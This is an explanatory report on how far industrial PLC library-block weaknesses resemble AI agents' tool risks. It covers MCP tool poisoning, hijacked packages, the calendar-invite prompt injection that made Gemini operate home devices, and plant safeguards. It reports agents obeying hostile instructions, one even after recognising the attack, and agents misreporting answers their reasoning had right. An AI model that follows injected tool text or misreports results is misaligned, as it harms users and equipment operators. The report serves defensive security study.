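A newer or larger model isn't always safer. Claude Sonnet improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 5, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor, and the mid-sized Gemma 3 beat many larger models. Shaikh and Montaruli think these differences most likely come from how much each company has trained its models to resist such attacks. They also note that their scenarios came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data. A model that scored well here could do worse against new techniques.

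In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as an attack and then followed its instructions anyway. Similarly, in the experiments with false tool results, agents sometimes had the right number in their reasoning but gave the wrong one in their answer.

The frameworks provided little protection. None of them inspected tool descriptions. Attack success rates were between 23% and 26% for eight frameworks and for the setup without one. Two other frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios where the hostile server reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its way of running tools rarely completed the calls that the attacks needed. The researchers therefore warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice.

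They also built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine had only named another tool, as helpful descriptions often do.

Earlier tests produced higher figures. Shaikh and Montaruli cite the MCPTox benchmark, in which attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, but the benchmark counted calls that models requested and did not run them. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) used 32 test cases, and nearly every attack on the older model GPT-4o worked, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. It is hard to tell how much agents have improved because the tests used different models and scoring.

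The July 2026 tests mainly measured data theft. They did not measure whether an agent would take a harmful physical action, so plant operators can't use 0.4% or 49.7% to estimate their own risk.

### Who is supposed to check the descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the application, which can review tool calls, should protect against changed tools. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, said its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".

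Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said users should vet a server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

Microsoft has a point, since a hostile server can do plenty of damage without involving the model. But people often get servers from public directories where almost anyone can publish, and calling a server trusted in the documentation doesn't make it trustworthy. Together, the replies leave the checking to whoever installs the server, so a plant shouldn't assume that a software company has already done it.

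### An email tool that turned hostile

A tool can also become hostile after someone has approved it, for example when its developer publishes a malicious new version. Security researchers call this a rug pull. It exploits trust in settings, because the tool library no longer matches what someone reviewed.

One such package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the service Postmark. Someone other than Postmark had copied the company's MCP server from GitHub and published the copy under the same name on npm, a public collection of software packages. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions before releasing one that secretly copied every email to an outside server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this version came out on September 17, 2025, and that researchers described the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

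The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but that doesn't remove copies already installed. It is unclear how many people installed it. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643.

An agent using postmark-mcp had no failure to notice, because the email reached the right person and the agent could truthfully report that it had. The package did its normal job and hid an extra action, as Stuxnet's replacement for the Siemens library file had done. Confirming that the recipient got the email would not have exposed the hidden copy, so an independent check has to look for unwanted effects as well as confirm the intended ones.

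Attackers have since used the same approach on a larger scale. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned AI skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do) and later added code to the clones to steal login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that doesn't mean 1.7 million victims.

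Users can try to avoid unwanted updates by fixing, or "pinning", the version they install. However, the security company Corelight found that pinned MCP servers still silently downloaded new versions of other code they depended on (reported in Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*).

### Malware that runs before the first tool call

Some malicious packages exploit a person's trust that a tool behaves as described. They do their damage once that person starts the server, so they don't need to mislead the model.

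The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes fake servers, found by the security company Apiiro, that claimed to help users of two cryptocurrency exchanges check their trading volume and rewards. In Apiiro's test, malware started on a Windows computer before the agent had called any tool. The malware could steal data and swap a cryptocurrency address the user had copied for one belonging to the attackers.

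Asking the user to approve each tool call would not have helped, because the malware was already running before an approval prompt could appear. A more resistant model would not have helped either, because the attack never goes through the model. Claude Fable 5's low rate in the poisoning tests is therefore irrelevant here.

The attackers had also made the projects look popular and well maintained. Of the 1,319 accounts that had endorsed, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made nearly all the code changes, which kept the projects looking active. In 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, one of the attackers' projects came first. An engineer who chose a server by its ranking, apparent popularity and recent updates could easily have picked one of them.

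Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments to the attackers' addresses but did not say how many victims there were. The figure does not measure what victims lost.

Checking who published a package would expose an impostor like postmark-mcp, but it doesn't help when attackers compromise a genuine package. That happened in September 2026 to MemOS, an open-source system that gives agents a memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reports that two genuine MemOS packages installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

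### How common flawed servers are

An attacker may not need to publish anything if an honest server has a flaw that lets outsiders misuse it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, looked for such flaws in MCP servers on the public internet. He found 640 working servers during July 2026 and tested 414 of them:

| Finding | Servers (of 414) |
|---|---|
| No OAuth, a common standard for controlling access | 380 (92%) |
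| Tool poisoning | 47 (11%) |
| Flaws that could let an outsider run commands | 38 (9%) |
| Prompt injection | 22 (5%) |

Many of the servers counted in the 92% figure had another form of login, such as a password-like key, so the figure overstates how many were open to anyone. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without any login. An earlier survey of 7,973 remote servers, which Shaikh and Montaruli cite, found that about 41% had no login. Neither sample is representative, so the true share could be below 23% or above 41%.

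Some of the 47 servers with tool-poisoning findings may have been honest, because Padilla's tests also flag a server if an outsider's request could alter its tools or if the tools change without notice. Most counts in the table rely on signs of a problem that his software detected automatically, and he had not yet measured how often the software was wrong.

The evidence is firmer for the 68 flaws that he confirmed by hand and reported to the developers. He had made 19 public and describes three in detail. One server let an outsider manipulate its database searches, and another could reach internal cloud services that it should not have been able to access. The third let an outsider's text override the instructions given to a language model. The developers fixed all three.

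More alarmingly, the 640 servers offered 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring a login. These tools worked as their developers intended, so an update would not necessarily remove the danger.

Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers in one scan had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments. These disappearances make it hard to contact a server's owner or confirm a repair, because the same faulty code may reappear at another address.

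The study had one author and covered only servers on the public internet, not those that run on a user's own computer. These local servers may be the majority, and they would include many of the wrappers that connect agents to industrial equipment.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities among 119 public records. Most were high or critical in severity, and the common types let attackers run commands or read files they shouldn't have been able to access. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers. Both studies counted previously reported flaws, so they don't show what proportion of servers have one.

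### The calendar invitation that opened the shutters

A tool with no flaws can still deliver hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, document, web page or other text that an agent will read while working for someone else. The tool fetches the text correctly, and the model then follows the attacker's instructions.

This attack exploits trust in reports, but unusually, the report is accurate. If a calendar tool returns an invitation's title, the invitation really does have that title, and checking the calendar again would confirm it. The model goes wrong by treating the title as an instruction.

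Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that such an attack could have physical effects. They put hostile text in the titles of calendar invitations and sent them to their own accounts. When one of the researchers asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about upcoming events, it read the titles and later operated devices in a Tel Aviv apartment. The lights went out, shutters rolled up on four windows, and the boiler came on, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). The researchers told Wired they believed this was the first attack on a generative AI system with consequences in the physical world.

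The attack needed no special equipment or access to the model. An attacker would need the victim's email address, and the victim would have to have household devices connected to Gemini and ask it about the calendar.

Google disputed how realistic the conditions were. Andy Wen, a Google security manager, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who could add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of their 14 attacks had used emails or shared documents instead. This only partly answers Google's objection, because all the attacks on household devices used the calendar.

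Google still treated the problem as serious. The researchers reported it in February 2025, and Google had introduced fixes for all users by the time they presented their work in August. Gemini now asks users to confirm more of its actions, and separate models check the material it reads for hostile instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes further measures, including reminding the model to stick to the user's task and removing suspicious links. Wen said no malicious hackers had used the flaws.

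Asking the user for confirmation is particularly useful with physical devices because it still works when the model fails to recognise an attack. A user who asked only about the week's meetings would probably notice if the agent asked to open the shutters.

The overall effectiveness of the fixes is harder to judge. Nassi and colleagues estimated that good defences would reduce the risk of an attacker opening the windows from critical to medium, and the risk to the boiler and lights from high to low. But they based these scores on defences they had proposed themselves, and did not repeat the attacks against Google's fixes. In April 2026, Gavish wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Gemini had become much better at ignoring hostile instructions, but he did not say how often attacks still succeeded. He also wrote that a company cannot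 solve this problem once and then move on.

### No known case at an industrial site

A limited search of news coverage found no public case of anyone using a plant's own agent against it through the agent's tools. The closest is the August 2026 campaign against Siemens PLCs, but Greig describes attackers using AI to write their own scripts rather than taking over an agent that a plant had installed.

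Such a case might not exist yet because few plants seem to let agents change anything on running equipment, and an attacker who finds a poorly protected PLC on the internet doesn't need an agent. A case could also have gone unrecognised, because the plant's records might show only an authorised agent making a permitted call, which would look much like a mistake by the agent.

The known malicious packages targeted developers, people sending email and cryptocurrency traders. But an engineering workstation is a poor place to try an unfamiliar MCP server, even one that has nothing to do with the plant, because malware on the workstation could reach the PLCs.

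## How far does the comparison between library blocks and agent tools hold?

Library blocks and agent tools are most alike in that other people can change the values they depend on, and whoever uses them tends to accept their reports. The comparison is weaker for uniformity and hidden code, and weakest for default settings and inaccurate descriptions.

| Property | Library blocks | Agent tools | Does the comparison hold? |
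|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity across sites | A vendor's block is the same in every plant | Tools vary, but many agents use the same few models | Partly |
| Hidden code | Engineers often can't open the block | Engineers can often read the code, but the model gets only a description | Partly |
| Settings left at default | The default may suit the plant, but nothing restores it after a change | The default itself is often the problem | Weakly |
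| State that others can change | An intruder on the network can change stored values | A provider can change the service behind a tool | Yes |
| Descriptions that differ from behaviour | The blocks in the Lancaster studies ran as designed | About one tool in ten does something its description doesn't match | Weakly |
| Reports taken as fact | The program acts on a block's output without question | Agents often repeat false results, though they can object | Yes, with that exception |

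### Uniformity across sites

Green and colleagues could study a vendor's block once and recognise it elsewhere because its memory layout never varied. Agent tools are more diverse. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 MCP servers that users install on their own computers. Of these, 195 started, and they offered 2,766 tools. No tool closely matched one on another server in name and description.

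Afsar compared only the wording of the tools' descriptions, so tools with different descriptions could still share code. According to *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026), copying is pervasive among MCP projects. Two wrappers could therefore look unrelated but have the same fault.

Uniformity is also less useful to an attacker with agent tools. An MCP server lists its tools and usually describes each one, so the attacker has little left to recognise.

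The model is probably more uniform across plants than the wrapper, since plants with entirely different wrappers could use the same model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoning tests, the choice of model made the biggest difference to the results. A weakness in a popular model could affect every plant that used it.

### Hidden code and Thompson's compiler

An open-source wrapper has an advantage over a locked block because an engineer can read its code, but the model can't. In the simulated factory built by Köhle and colleagues, the agent had each tool's name, description and input format, while only the MCP server held the machine's address and commands. The researchers count this as a benefit because an engineer can replace a machine's function by updating the server without changing the agent. But it also means that the code behind a tool can change without any sign to the agent.

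Some tools are also closed to engineers. Afsar found that the share of registered servers that run only on a provider's computers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between July and August 2026, but warns that two measurements don't establish a trend. Even if such a provider publishes its source code, a customer can't easily confirm that the provider is running that version.

Reading source code also cannot reveal changes made when the code is translated into instructions a computer can run. Thompson described such a case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture. He had tampered with a compiler, the program that does this translation. Whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. It also added the tampering to any new copy of the compiler, so Thompson could delete it from the compiler's source and leave nothing wrong in the source of either program.

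Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Stuxnet fits this well because it replaced the Siemens library file that engineers viewed the PLC through, and the replacement hid the change from them. The postmark-mcp package fits too, although there the hostile code was in the package itself.

No plant can follow Thompson's moral literally, because none writes all the software in its controllers. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, reads the lecture more practically, as a reason to place independent limits on what important systems can do. Thompson suggests in his subtitle that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Engineers already trust established PLC vendors in this way. It is harder to trust an unknown developer of an MCP server, especially since attackers have faked the signs of a popular project.

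Thompson's warning doesn't cover the Lancaster findings, though. His compiler was malicious, while the Lancaster blocks were sound but used values that outsiders could change. A plant that had written such a block itself could have had the same problem. Maesschalck and colleagues worried that engineers' own code might be more vulnerable than the vendor's, because engineers are less likely to follow secure programming practices.

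### Two different problems with defaults

A default input in a PLC is vulnerable even when its value is right, because nothing restores that value if someone later changes it. The tank's alarm delay, which is correctly set to zero, has this weakness.

With agent tools, the default settings are more often at fault. Some OPC UA servers come with write tools on or encryption off, and these defaults are risky even if nobody changes them.

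The unmentioned limit on date searches in the archive studied by Jeffries was a subtler version of this problem. Some limit is reasonable, because a model can't usefully read thousands of results at once. But the archive held more documents from each of 90 years than one search could return. A developer who tested the tool on a year with fewer documents would have seen a complete and correct answer.

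An engineer can find an unsafe tool setting by reading the settings file once, whereas a PLC's default input can pass a single inspection and change the next day. A wrapper that loads its settings from a file is also harder to alter from outside, because an intruder would need access to the computer that holds the file. Setting every input explicitly would therefore help a wrapper much less than it would help a library block. In both cases, the setting may be one that nobody actively chose, so nobody feels responsible for checking it.

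### Values and services that others can change

*ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to MCP tools over 77 days and found seven tools whose behaviour had drifted. A hosted service could change while the user's pinned version number stayed the same.

Another tool, which lists the folders a file server may access, also began to return a different result. The researchers left it out of their count because a change on their own computer, not in the server, caused the difference. But it is the closest match to the Lancaster findings, because the result changed while the code stayed the same.

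Changes to what an agent's tool can do are hard to spot in public records. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers in the MCP registry. None contained the definitions of a server's tools, because the registry's format has no place for them. An engineer therefore can't tell from these records whether a tool that was read-only last month can now write.

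In the Lancaster experiments, an intruder changed a value, but a tool's provider is entitled to update its own service and may be trying to improve it. Better access controls at the plant would keep out the intruder but would not prevent the provider's updates.

Connecting an agent also lets another party change values in the PLC. The Lancaster attacks required an attacker who already had network access, and a plant that gives its agent a write tool deliberately grants some of that access. If the agent could write to an alarm delay that the program never refreshes, one mistaken write would last as long as a malicious one.

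### What descriptions leave out

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a tool inconsistent if it does something different from what its description says, or has effects that the description doesn't disclose. They built an automated checker around a language model and ran it on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found 1,907 inconsistent tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

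The most common fault was a tool description that included an ability the code lacked. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on an exchange would ask the user for confirmation, but its code submitted the order directly. If a plant's write tool had this fault, an agent could propose a risky pump speed, assuming a person would review it.

The checker can be wrong, but about 96% of the real tools it flagged in a separate test were in fact inconsistent. Only 8.27% of the servers account for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools.

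Unlike tool poisoning, a mismatch between a tool's description and its code often involves no attacker. A developer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature that was never finished.

There is no comparable count for library blocks. Vendor code contains bugs, but the Lancaster studies were not about inaccurate manuals. The manual for the open-source sensor block described the alarm delay correctly but gave unwise advice about it.

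An inaccurate description probably matters more when a model reads it. Shi and colleagues point out that people can sometimes use experience and judgement to compensate for a poor description, whereas an agent relies on the description to decide which tool to call and how to call it. The tank's engineer can also test a block with real water before relying on it, but an agent may choose a tool seconds before using it on running equipment.

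An agent could use MCP's annotations to see whether a tool is marked as read-only, but 58.8% of the tools in Afsar's sample had no annotations. Each server in the sample had annotations on either all of its tools or none.

### Noticing that a report is wrong

A PLC applies the same rules on every scan, so an engineer has to anticipate each fault and write a check for it. If the level sensor is stuck at 3.1 metres, the program keeps using 3.1 unless it includes a check for a stuck sensor.

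Agents can sometimes work around faults that nobody programmed them to handle. In the simulated factory, they did this with machines that falsely reported success. When one station's products kept failing inspection, an agent suggested in its reasoning that it try the other assembly station, in case the first was causing the defects. No library block could do that, so the comparison understates what agents can do here.

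An agent can notice a contradiction only if it has something to compare a report with. Yang and colleagues found that agents used false search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, probably because the agents were less likely to know the answer already. A tank's level can change by the minute, so an agent has little basis for doubting a false reading.

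Being able to answer a question correctly may not protect an agent from a false report either. In another test by the same researchers, agents had a second model read a long document and report back. When the report contained a false claim, the agents used it in 94.7% of cases. The rate was still 91.9% on questions they had answered correctly without help.

Agents are also harder to test than PLC programs, which should produce the same outputs when given the same inputs and stored values. The single agent in the simulated factory got past the faulty conveyor only some of the time, so one successful trial would have proved little. A check written into a PLC may cover only one fault, but it runs on every scan.

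### Hardy's confused deputy

Words in a document or a tool's result can change what an AI agent does next, but text can't normally change what a PLC does. If someone names a tank "open the valve", the PLC only stores those words unless an engineer has written a rule that acts on them.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) helps to explain the danger with what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could name a file to receive extra output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler was allowed to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

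The compiler contained no hostile code. The problem, according to Hardy, was that it "serves two masters": it held some permissions from the user and some from the company, and could not keep the two sets separate. A program that someone tricks into misusing its authority in this way is called a confused deputy.

Hardy also asked when the code had become wrong. It was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler permission to write in the system folder. Similarly, every component at a plant could be correct until the plant connects an agent through permissions originally meant for operators' screens, which gives the agent access to all of them.

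*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term to cases where an agent uses its own permission to do something for a user who lacks that permission. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. At a plant, a contractor who is only allowed to view the tank's data might ask an agent to change the pump's speed. The PLC would receive a valid request from the agent's connection, with nothing to show that it came from the contractor.

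*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from Hardy's case. An agent's decision depends on the wording of its input and partly on chance. Its authority may come through a chain of people, companies and other agents. And the harmful request can arrive inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's user gave the compiler an explicit command. *DelegateGuard* (2026) similarly describes the confused deputy problem as now reaching agents through the content they have to read.

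In the calendar attack on Gemini, the user was entitled to open the shutters. The sender of the invitation was not, but had never been a user of the system, so a check of the user's permissions would have found nothing wrong.

PLCs can be confused deputies too. In the attack Derbyshire demonstrated in 2025, one controller forwarded an attacker's requests to another, but only over a link that engineers had already set up. An agent, by contrast, can combine any of its tools in ways that nobody planned.

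In Hardy's remedy, the user gives the compiler a capability, which is a permission for one particular file, along with the request. The compiler then uses that permission to write the user's output and has no reason to use its own broader one. This is harder to do for an agent, because the model reads text from several sources together and may not keep track of whose request it is carrying out.

### Decades of service and quick repairs

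Derbyshire and colleagues note that some industrial control systems stay in operation for decades. That leaves the systems' weaknesses exposed for a long time. Publishing the Lancaster findings doesn't seem to have changed habits much. Four years after the first Lancaster paper, Derbyshire wrote that PLC programmers still widely used and trusted the vendor's blocks.

Developers can repair agent tools much faster than library blocks. Jeffries found misleading tool outputs still in use in the archive system, and they were fixed during the research. He then found similar faults in OpenClaw and Hermes, two well-known open-source agent systems, and proposed corrections to both. The OpenClaw project had accepted its correction by the time his paper came out.

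Many developers don't use this advantage. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the MCP registry for 89 days. Among servers observed for at least ten intervals, three quarters had registry entries that never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. A server's code can change while its entry stays the same, so these figures don't measure repairs directly. But more than a third of the servers in Afsar's sample didn't start, which suggests that many developers have stopped maintaining their servers.

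A plant could easily end up with a wrapper that nobody maintains. Once engineers have tested it with their equipment, they have good reason to leave it alone, as they do with a PLC, though the S7-300 still has a manufacturer that supports it.

### The case that the comparison misleads

A critic could accept these similarities and still reject the comparison, because the Lancaster findings depend on how a PLC stores its default inputs, and wrappers don't generally work this way. Without that mechanism, the two cases may share only the fact that people rely on things they haven't checked, which is also true of lifts and prescription drugs.

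The comparison could also lead engineers to focus on the tools when the fault lies in the model. In the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, models raised a motor's speed when told to reduce it, although the tools worked correctly. Nothing in a library block corresponds to a model that misreads its instructions or obeys a stranger's email. Engineers who fixed the default settings and reviewed every wrapper could wrongly conclude that their agent was safe.

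The evidence comes mostly from laboratories. No known attack on a plant has used the default-input weakness, and none has turned a plant's own agent against it through the agent's tools. A resemblance between two demonstrated weaknesses doesn't show that either is a pressing danger.

The critic is right about the mechanism and the model. Many of the ways an agent can fail have no precedent in library blocks, and engineers who know only the PLC research would miss them.

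But the two settings share a more specific problem than unchecked trust. In both, a component can work as designed and still mislead because its normal-looking output doesn't show a relevant fact, such as a changed alarm delay, a search limit or a pump in manual mode. Many failures don't fit this description, including misread instructions, poisoned tools and malware that runs when someone installs a package.

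The comparison also predicts which checks will fail. Reading the component's code won't reveal the problem if the code is sound, and neither will having someone else read the same output. In industrial controllers, ordinary vulnerability scanners missed what the Lancaster researchers found. In one of Jeffries's tests on AI agents, the checking models accepted every false answer about a total, a search limit or an estimate when the tool's output left out the relevant fact.

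The comparison is also useful in practice because library blocks and agent tools can be part of the same system. Suppose an attack or an engineer's mistake has made the tank's alarm delay wrong, and the water is already too high. The alarm block is still waiting, so it outputs "no alarm". The wrapper reads that output correctly and the agent relays it accurately, telling the operator that there are no alarms even though the tank is about to overflow.

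## Which safeguards carry over from plants to agents' tools?

Most plant safeguards have a useful counterpart for agents, and some protect against an agent's mistakes without change. The safeguards with the most evidence behind them work outside the model, by refusing a forbidden command or by measuring what the equipment did. There is much less evidence for signing tools and fixing their versions. No study has shown how often any of these safeguards prevents an accident at a working plant.

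| In the plant | For an agent's tools | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can reach the PLC | Offer few tools, read-only where possible | Indirect |
| Set every block input explicitly | State each input's unit and range, and enforce them in code | Tests on a smart lamp |
| Check commands in the PLC | Check commands against rules and the equipment's current state | An airline-booking test and a few trials on real equipment |
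| Compare separate measurements | Check the physical result before retrying | Simulated office tasks |
| Raise an alarm when a fixed value changes | Sign and pin tools, and raise an alert when one changes | No direct tests |
| Keep a separate safety system | Keep the same system out of the agent's reach | No direct tests |

### Fewer routes to the controller

Green and colleagues treat restricted network access as the minimum. A plant should keep its PLCs off widely accessible networks and use filters that can limit which parts of a PLC's memory even a trusted computer may request. They also suggest that vendors redesign their blocks so that all useful data leaves through defined outputs. Operator screens would then not need to read a block's own memory, and the PLC could refuse every network request for it.

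For an agent, the equivalent is a short list of tools, most of them read-only. A line in the wrapper's settings file can make the wrapper read-only, but removing write permission on the OPC UA server is more reliable because it still blocks writes if someone has misconfigured the wrapper.

The attack tests by Zhou and colleagues show why permission to read should not include permission to write. An agent read valid data from a PLC in 142 runs, and in 141 of those the PLC also accepted a change from the agent. The researchers recommend giving legitimate users detailed monitoring data without automatically letting them change anything.

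A read-only agent can still cause harm if it misreports the tank's level and an operator acts on the false reading, but the operator at least has a chance to notice the error.

*Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 practices usually called the Top 20, has advice on connecting another company's equipment. That advice also suits agents that need to write data. The outside party should be able to read or write only the data that the owner has explicitly made available. If the owner can't arrange that, a separate PLC can sit between the two sides and hold the data they exchange. An agent could write its requested pump speed to the separate PLC, and the tank's own PLC could fetch the number, check it, and then use or reject it.

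Assistants that write PLC code need a different kind of limit. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant with four levels of access: giving advice, displaying code, compiling it and loading it into the PLC. An engineer has to trigger the compilation and explicitly confirm the loading, so the assistant can't change a running machine on its own.

### Inputs with a stated range

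Green and colleagues recommend setting every block input explicitly, though they say this won't stop all attacks. Tool wrappers have no scan cycle to restore their settings, so the nearest equivalent is to state what each tool input means and enforce it with ordinary code.

The Top 20 recommends checking input values in the PLC as well as on the operator's screen, because an attacker can bypass the screen. In its example, a valve pressure must be between 0 and 100. If the PLC receives a number outside that range, it can substitute a safe value, or keep the last correct one and record the event. The list recommends similar checks on timers, including those that delay an alarm.

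These checks work just as well when the bad number comes from a model, so an engineer who has already written them for operators' screens doesn't need to write a separate version for agents.

Yang (2026) built similar checks into the Device Context Protocol (DCP), which connects a model to small devices such as lamps and sensors. Each device has a file that lists the commands it accepts, the unit and range of each number, and the permission each command requires. A program called the bridge checks every call before anything reaches the device. Some commands also allow a dry run, which returns a predicted result without changing anything.

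To test DCP, Yang gave five models prompts designed to produce bad calls to a smart lamp. The models could set its brightness, change its label or reboot it. Yang ran the models' 675 calls through the checks of DCP and three alternatives, including plain MCP.

DCP blocked all 138 calls in which a model tried to reboot the lamp without permission, while plain MCP blocked none. DCP also blocked 125 of 160 calls (78%) that followed a prompt injection, compared with 1% for plain MCP. The added delay was negligible. On the same hardware, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 milliseconds with a simpler format without these checks.

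The 78% is less impressive than it looks. In 153 of the 160 calls, the model had only copied the hostile text into the lamp's label, and DCP's limits on text stopped 118 of these. Yang had added those limits after an early run showed they were missing. In the other seven, the model followed the attacker's instructions and tried to reboot the lamp, and DCP blocked all seven attempts.

Range checks had few impossible numbers to catch, because the models had usually changed them to valid ones. When asked for a brightness of 200, for example, they mostly sent 100. That is harmless for a lamp, but a pump that runs at full speed because someone typed an impossible number could be dangerous. A range check would allow it, because full speed is a valid setting.

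A well-written description in OpenAPI, an established format for web services, did as well as DCP in these tests. The protection therefore comes from declaring and enforcing permissions and limits, which an engineer could also do in an MCP wrapper. DCP's particular advantage is that it fits on very small chips.

### Commands that are safe only sometimes

Opening the tank's inlet valve is safe when the tank is half full but dangerous when it is nearly overflowing, so a fixed range isn't enough to decide whether to open it.

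*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four language models on 15 commands of this kind. Each command appeared twice, once with the equipment in a state that made the command safe and once in a state that made it unsafe. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" appeared with the tank at 50% and at 96%. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly both times.

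When the models received only the command, none could reliably tell the safe case from the unsafe one, and adding the safety rules didn't help. No model could have told them apart, however capable, because the text was identical in both cases. Guessing doesn't help either, because a model that allows the command with probability *q* is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one, so on average it gets exactly one of the two right.

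When the models also received the equipment's state, they scored 13, 11, 4 and 0 out of 15. These were small models with downloadable weights, and stronger ones would probably do better. An ordinary program that applied the rules scored 15, as it had to, because the researchers used the same rules to define the right answers. Its score does show that the rules and the state together were enough to decide every case.

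The study also shows why a safety filter's accuracy figure can be misleading for plants. Without information about the equipment's state, one model allowed every command and was right 34% of the time, while another refused every command and was right 66% of the time. The second model scored higher only because the test had more unsafe cases than safe ones. In a plant, it would also block every legitimate command.

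*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how such rules affect an agent's work. The agents handled airline bookings with tools that would carry out any properly formed request, even one the airline's policy prohibited, much like the OPC UA wrapper that writes any number of the right type. With the small model GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final booking records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

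The researchers added four gates. Each is a short piece of code that compares a proposed action with the current records and rejects it if it breaks a rule. The agent then receives the reason and can try something else. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. This measure matters more to a plant that repeats the same job every day.

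Gates were especially useful when users gave false information. In one task, the user tried to mislead the agent into granting a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts because the gate checked the records rather than what the user said. Agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though only in a single run. Gates brought no improvement in a retail test where the tools already enforced the shop's rules. If a plant's PLC already rejects a command, repeating that rule in the wrapper therefore adds little except a clearer message for the agent.

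In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change settings on an air-drying plant in South Korea that several research groups use every day. Every command, whichever model sent it, passed through the same code, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently made a change. The code also limited the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforced a wait between changes. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the quantity they were controlling into its target range.

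Limits on step size and frequency usefully supplement a simple range. If an agent misreads a reply and repeats "increase the speed by 20", the waiting time between changes can block the second request before it reaches the pump. But 14 runs are better evidence of whether agents can work within such limits than of how many accidents the limits would prevent.

Two systems for scientific equipment also put their limits in the software that controls the hardware. In *APEXA* (2026), five checks run before any command reaches a motor. No unsafe command got through in 200 tests with four leading models, although the motor controller was simulated. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a coating machine. Its safety layer protects the machine but can't assess coating quality, which is checked with separate measurements that the agent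 can't alter or select. Nobody has tested that safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

### A stuck valve and a filling tank

All the checks so far examine a command before the equipment acts on it, so they can't help if the command is correct but the equipment doesn't carry it out.

Suppose an agent sets the tank's inlet valve to 20%. A fully open valve lets in 50 litres a minute, and the flow is proportional to the opening, so 20% should give 10 litres a minute. Outflow is also 10 litres a minute, so the level should stay constant. The tool reports "valve at 20%", but the valve is stuck at 60%.

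The real inflow is 60% of 50, or 30 litres a minute. With 10 flowing out, the tank gains 20 litres a minute. It has room for another 400 litres, so it will overflow in 20 minutes.

| Minutes since the command | Valve position, if the reading repeats the command | Expected extra water | Extra water shown by a level sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 litres | 0 litres |
| 2 | 20% | 0 litres | 40 litres |
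| 10 | 20% | 0 litres | 200 litres |
| 20 | 20% | 0 litres | 400 litres (full) |

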